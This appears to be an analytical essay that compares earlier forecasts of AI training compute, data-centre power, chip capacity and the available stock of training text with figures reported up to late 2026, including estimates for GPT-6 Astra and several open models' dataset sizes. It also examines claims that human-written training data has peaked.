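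There were also reasons to expect slower growth. Redwood Research predicted that training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year, partly because training runs would stop getting longer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to better returns from post-training, which OpenAI couldn't yet scale up to the size of GPT-4.5's run. If the largest runs grow 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra, they will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030, as forecast, but if they grow 1.8-fold a year, they will reach it in 2035.

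Reports about the hardware are consistent with the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 GPUs in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days, but gives no source for the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site had the computing power of 250,000 H100 chips from December 2025 until the following spring, which is about what 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips would provide. Those chips would perform between 8 × 10²⁶ and 1 × 10²⁷ operations if they ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 to 120 days. The estimate of training compute may itself come from the number of chips, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

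Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects the next model to need 400,000 GPUs. At the same speed and run length, they would provide about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is the size of run Nesov thought Abilene could support in 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to have enough chips for such a run by November. Nesov was therefore roughly right about the hardware, but the known run there was a quarter of that size.

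### Did the efficiency gains arrive?

Epoch AI's power forecast relied on better chips, 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs. GPT-6 Astra is a rough test of all three. Infobae assumes that a rack of 72 GPUs draws 140 kilowatts and that cooling and other equipment add 50%. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would need about 290 megawatts.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Path for September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
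| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁶ | Nearly 10²⁷ |
| Power (megawatts) | 27 | 180 | 290 |
| Length of run (days) | 72 | 107 | 90 to 120 |
| FLOP per megawatt-day | 1.9 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²² to 3.8 × 10²² |

On these figures, OpenAI got 1.5 to 2 times as many operations from each unit of energy as Meta had two years earlier, slightly less than the 2.1 times on Epoch AI's path. It made up the difference by using more power. Better chips alone, improving 1.28-fold a year, would have given a 1.7-fold gain, so the result fits a run that used mostly 16-bit numbers, but it also fits one that used 8-bit numbers inefficiently. OpenAI hasn't said which format it used.

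Data centres offer a second test. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold a year), while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year). Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that computing power per watt has improved about 1.4-fold a year at the largest sites, faster than the 1.28-fold Epoch AI assumed for chips.

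But the improvement varies a lot between sites. Epoch AI puts a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts. That is about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, only slightly better than the 1.7 kilowatts in Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates powered 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. A forecast based on New Carlisle would therefore assume about 40% more power for the same computation than one based on OpenAI.

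### Is there enough power?

Epoch AI expected a single campus to supply 1 to 5 gigawatts for a training run in 2030. The New Carlisle campus had reached the lower end of that range by 2026. It once held the record for computing power, but by November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

If the whole site worked on one model for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations with 16-bit numbers, or 10²⁸ with 8-bit numbers. The second figure matches the low end of Epoch AI's range for a single campus in 2030. But the site has several users, so a run that size would displace a lot of other work. Growth may also slow. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which implies an increase of only about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2.

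Developers have concentrated much less of their computing power in single training runs than the ceiling assumes. Epoch AI supposed that the leading company might devote 80% of its computing power to one run. GPT-6 Astra's training run used 290 megawatts, about 15% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Infobae puts the cost of the run at $500 million to $1 billion, or 1% to 2% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve users. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments and other work rather than final training runs.

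OpenAI could therefore train a model several times larger without more power. Power is on the projected path or ahead of it, but a developer would have to give up most of its other uses of compute for a training run near the ceiling.

### Is there enough chip capacity?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

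Emberson's earlier estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, was higher, at 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022. It covers all the chips in use instead of quarterly sales, and it includes the surge of 2023, so both estimates can be right. Over five years, the higher rate would produce four times as much computing power as the lower one.

Even the lower rate is slightly above the 2.3-fold annual growth in the middle case of the simple chip calculation for 2030. The actual starting point was also higher than that calculation assumed. It took production in 2024 to be 2 million H100s, which at that rate gives 6.6 million H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimated that customers had received about 15 million by late 2025. Some of the difference comes from older chips and chips made by companies other than Nvidia.

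If the total grows 2.5-fold a year from there, the 26% share that Epoch AI allowed for one training run will reach Epoch's median ceiling of 100 million H100-equivalents in mid-2029. If growth slows to 1.8-fold a year, that share will be 74 million at the end of 2030, within the published range of 20 million to 400 million. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite a projection of about 200 million AI chips worldwide by the end of 2028 in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, which is close to what 2.5-fold growth would give.

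Faster chips account for part of the growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the number of Google AI chips Broadcom shipped rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about 21% faster than in the previous quarter.

Chip supply didn't limit GPT-6 Astra, which used under 2% of the world's AI computing power. But if the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year and chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, a single run will need 26% of the total in mid-2031, or by the end of 2029 if runs grow fivefold a year. Epoch AI similarly says that companies' growth will depend more directly on chip production as they use a larger share of the world's chips.

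Lohn and Musser projected dates by which a training run would cost more than American GDP. The first was June 2026 and most have now passed, but GPT-6 Astra cost at least 30,000 times less than that. At the prices they used, it would have cost about $5 billion, five to ten times Infobae's estimate, which implies that compute per dollar has doubled roughly every 1.4 to 2 years. That is at least as fast as in their most optimistic case. The dates were wrong mainly because training compute grew much more slowly than the 11.5-fold a year they assumed.

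### The 2022 text forecast

Developers of open models still publish the sizes of their training datasets, though seldom how much of the text is repeated or synthetic.

| Model | Release | Tokens (trillions) | Words at 0.8 per token (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 | April 2025 | 36 | 29 |
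| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 | 14 |

Epoch AI also lists Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, at 29 trillion tokens, but that is probably an estimate.

Meta passed the 2022 estimate of 9 trillion words with Llama 3 in April 2024, close to the date when Villalobos and colleagues had projected that demand would reach it. A year later, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout had far exceeded the top of the estimated range, 17 trillion words.

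The main error was therefore in the estimated stock of text. Developers went past the supposed limit because they could filter more text from the web. Better data efficiency can't explain the larger datasets, since it would have let developers use less text for the same result.

The size of the error is less certain, because the 2022 estimate covered only English text written by people, and the later datasets contain other material. Qwen 3's tokens cover many languages and include text written by earlier Qwen models, while Llama 4 Scout's include images and video. For Qwen 3 to fall within the range, about 41% of its tokens would have to be repeated, synthetic or in languages other than English, which is quite possible. Synthetic text made up about 40% of Trinity Large's mixture. If its developers sampled the mixture evenly, they used only about 10 trillion tokens of non-synthetic text, slightly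 less than the 2022 stock.

The growth of datasets since 2024 shows that the old stock did not limit training, but it doesn't show that developers found several times as much good English writing.

### The 2024 text forecast

In their later forecast, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that text would run out between 2026 and 2032. Late 2026 is near the start of that window, so running out by now would have been early but not surprising. That nobody has shown it has happened is therefore only weak support for the forecast.

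Public data on demand supports the forecast until 2025. Llama 4 Scout's dataset was 2.7 times as large as that of Llama 3 a year earlier, while the forecast was for 2.4-fold growth a year. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites a figure from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that dataset size doubles every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year. The later open models in the table are smaller, and the developers of the largest closed models don't publish their dataset sizes. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model.

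Training compute gives another rough estimate. The next table applies different ratios of tokens to parameters to a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the approximate size of GPT-6 Astra. It then projects demand from December 2026, growing 2.4-fold a year, until it reaches an effective stock of 395 trillion tokens.

| Basis | Tokens in use in late 2026 (trillions) | Share of stock | Text runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
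| No growth since Llama 4 Scout | 40 | 10% | 2029.5 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 58 | 15% | 2029.1 |
| 100 tokens per parameter | 129 | 33% | 2028.2 |
| 2.4-fold growth since the start of 2024 | 129 | 33% | 2028.2 |
| 240 tokens per active parameter | 200 | 51% | 2027.7 |

Every date falls within the forecast window. If OpenAI used half of GPT-6 Astra's compute for reasoning training, the three dates based on compute are about five months later. This delay would reflect lower demand for text rather than a larger stock of it.

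The stock is still the least tested part of the forecast. The last row would mean that a developer had already used more than the whole effective stock under the lower estimate of 170 trillion tokens, which is scaled up from the RefinedWeb dataset, but only half of it under the published estimate. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is right without knowing how many distinct tokens the largest models were trained on and how often developers repeat them.

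### Has human data peaked?

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that AI had reached peak data. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He did not estimate how much text existed or how much of it developers had used.

Elon Musk went further in a livestream the following month. According to TRT World, he said "We've exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in AI training, and that this had happened the year before. He offered no figures either. Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute said the remark was in line with a recent paper suggesting that public data could run out by 2026. If Duncan meant the 2024 study by Villalobos and colleagues, 2026 was the early end of its interval, two years before the median.

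Sutskever is right about the supply, since the stock of text grows much more slowly than demand. But a nearly fixed stock can still contain text that developers haven't used. Four months after his talk, Alibaba and Meta released models trained on at least twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5.

Musk's claim is false if it refers to all public text. The largest disclosed datasets of 2024 had 15 trillion to 18 trillion tokens, while the indexed web has an estimated 510 trillion, or about 100 trillion after moderate filtering. The claim is closer to the truth for the best text, since English pages of DCLM-Baseline quality total only about 11 trillion tokens, less than Meta used for Llama 3. Musk's company later trained Grok 4 on a reportedly record amount of data, though some of it may have been synthetic.

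Both men may have been reacting to disappointing results from larger pretraining runs. Most reports blamed a shortage of reasonably good data, but Redwood Research points out that the public evidence is equally consistent with more pretraining bringing little improvement even on good data. For example, according to Transformer, Grok 4 wasn't judged markedly better than smaller models despite its larger dataset. Some people suspected that xAI's training methods lagged behind those of its competitors, so Grok 4's results don't settle which explanation is right.

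Better filtering may make data seem scarcer. Redwood Research suggests that as developers get better at finding the best text, they gain less from adding the rest, because they have already picked out the good text. A developer could then get disappointing results from larger datasets while most of the web's usable text was still unused.
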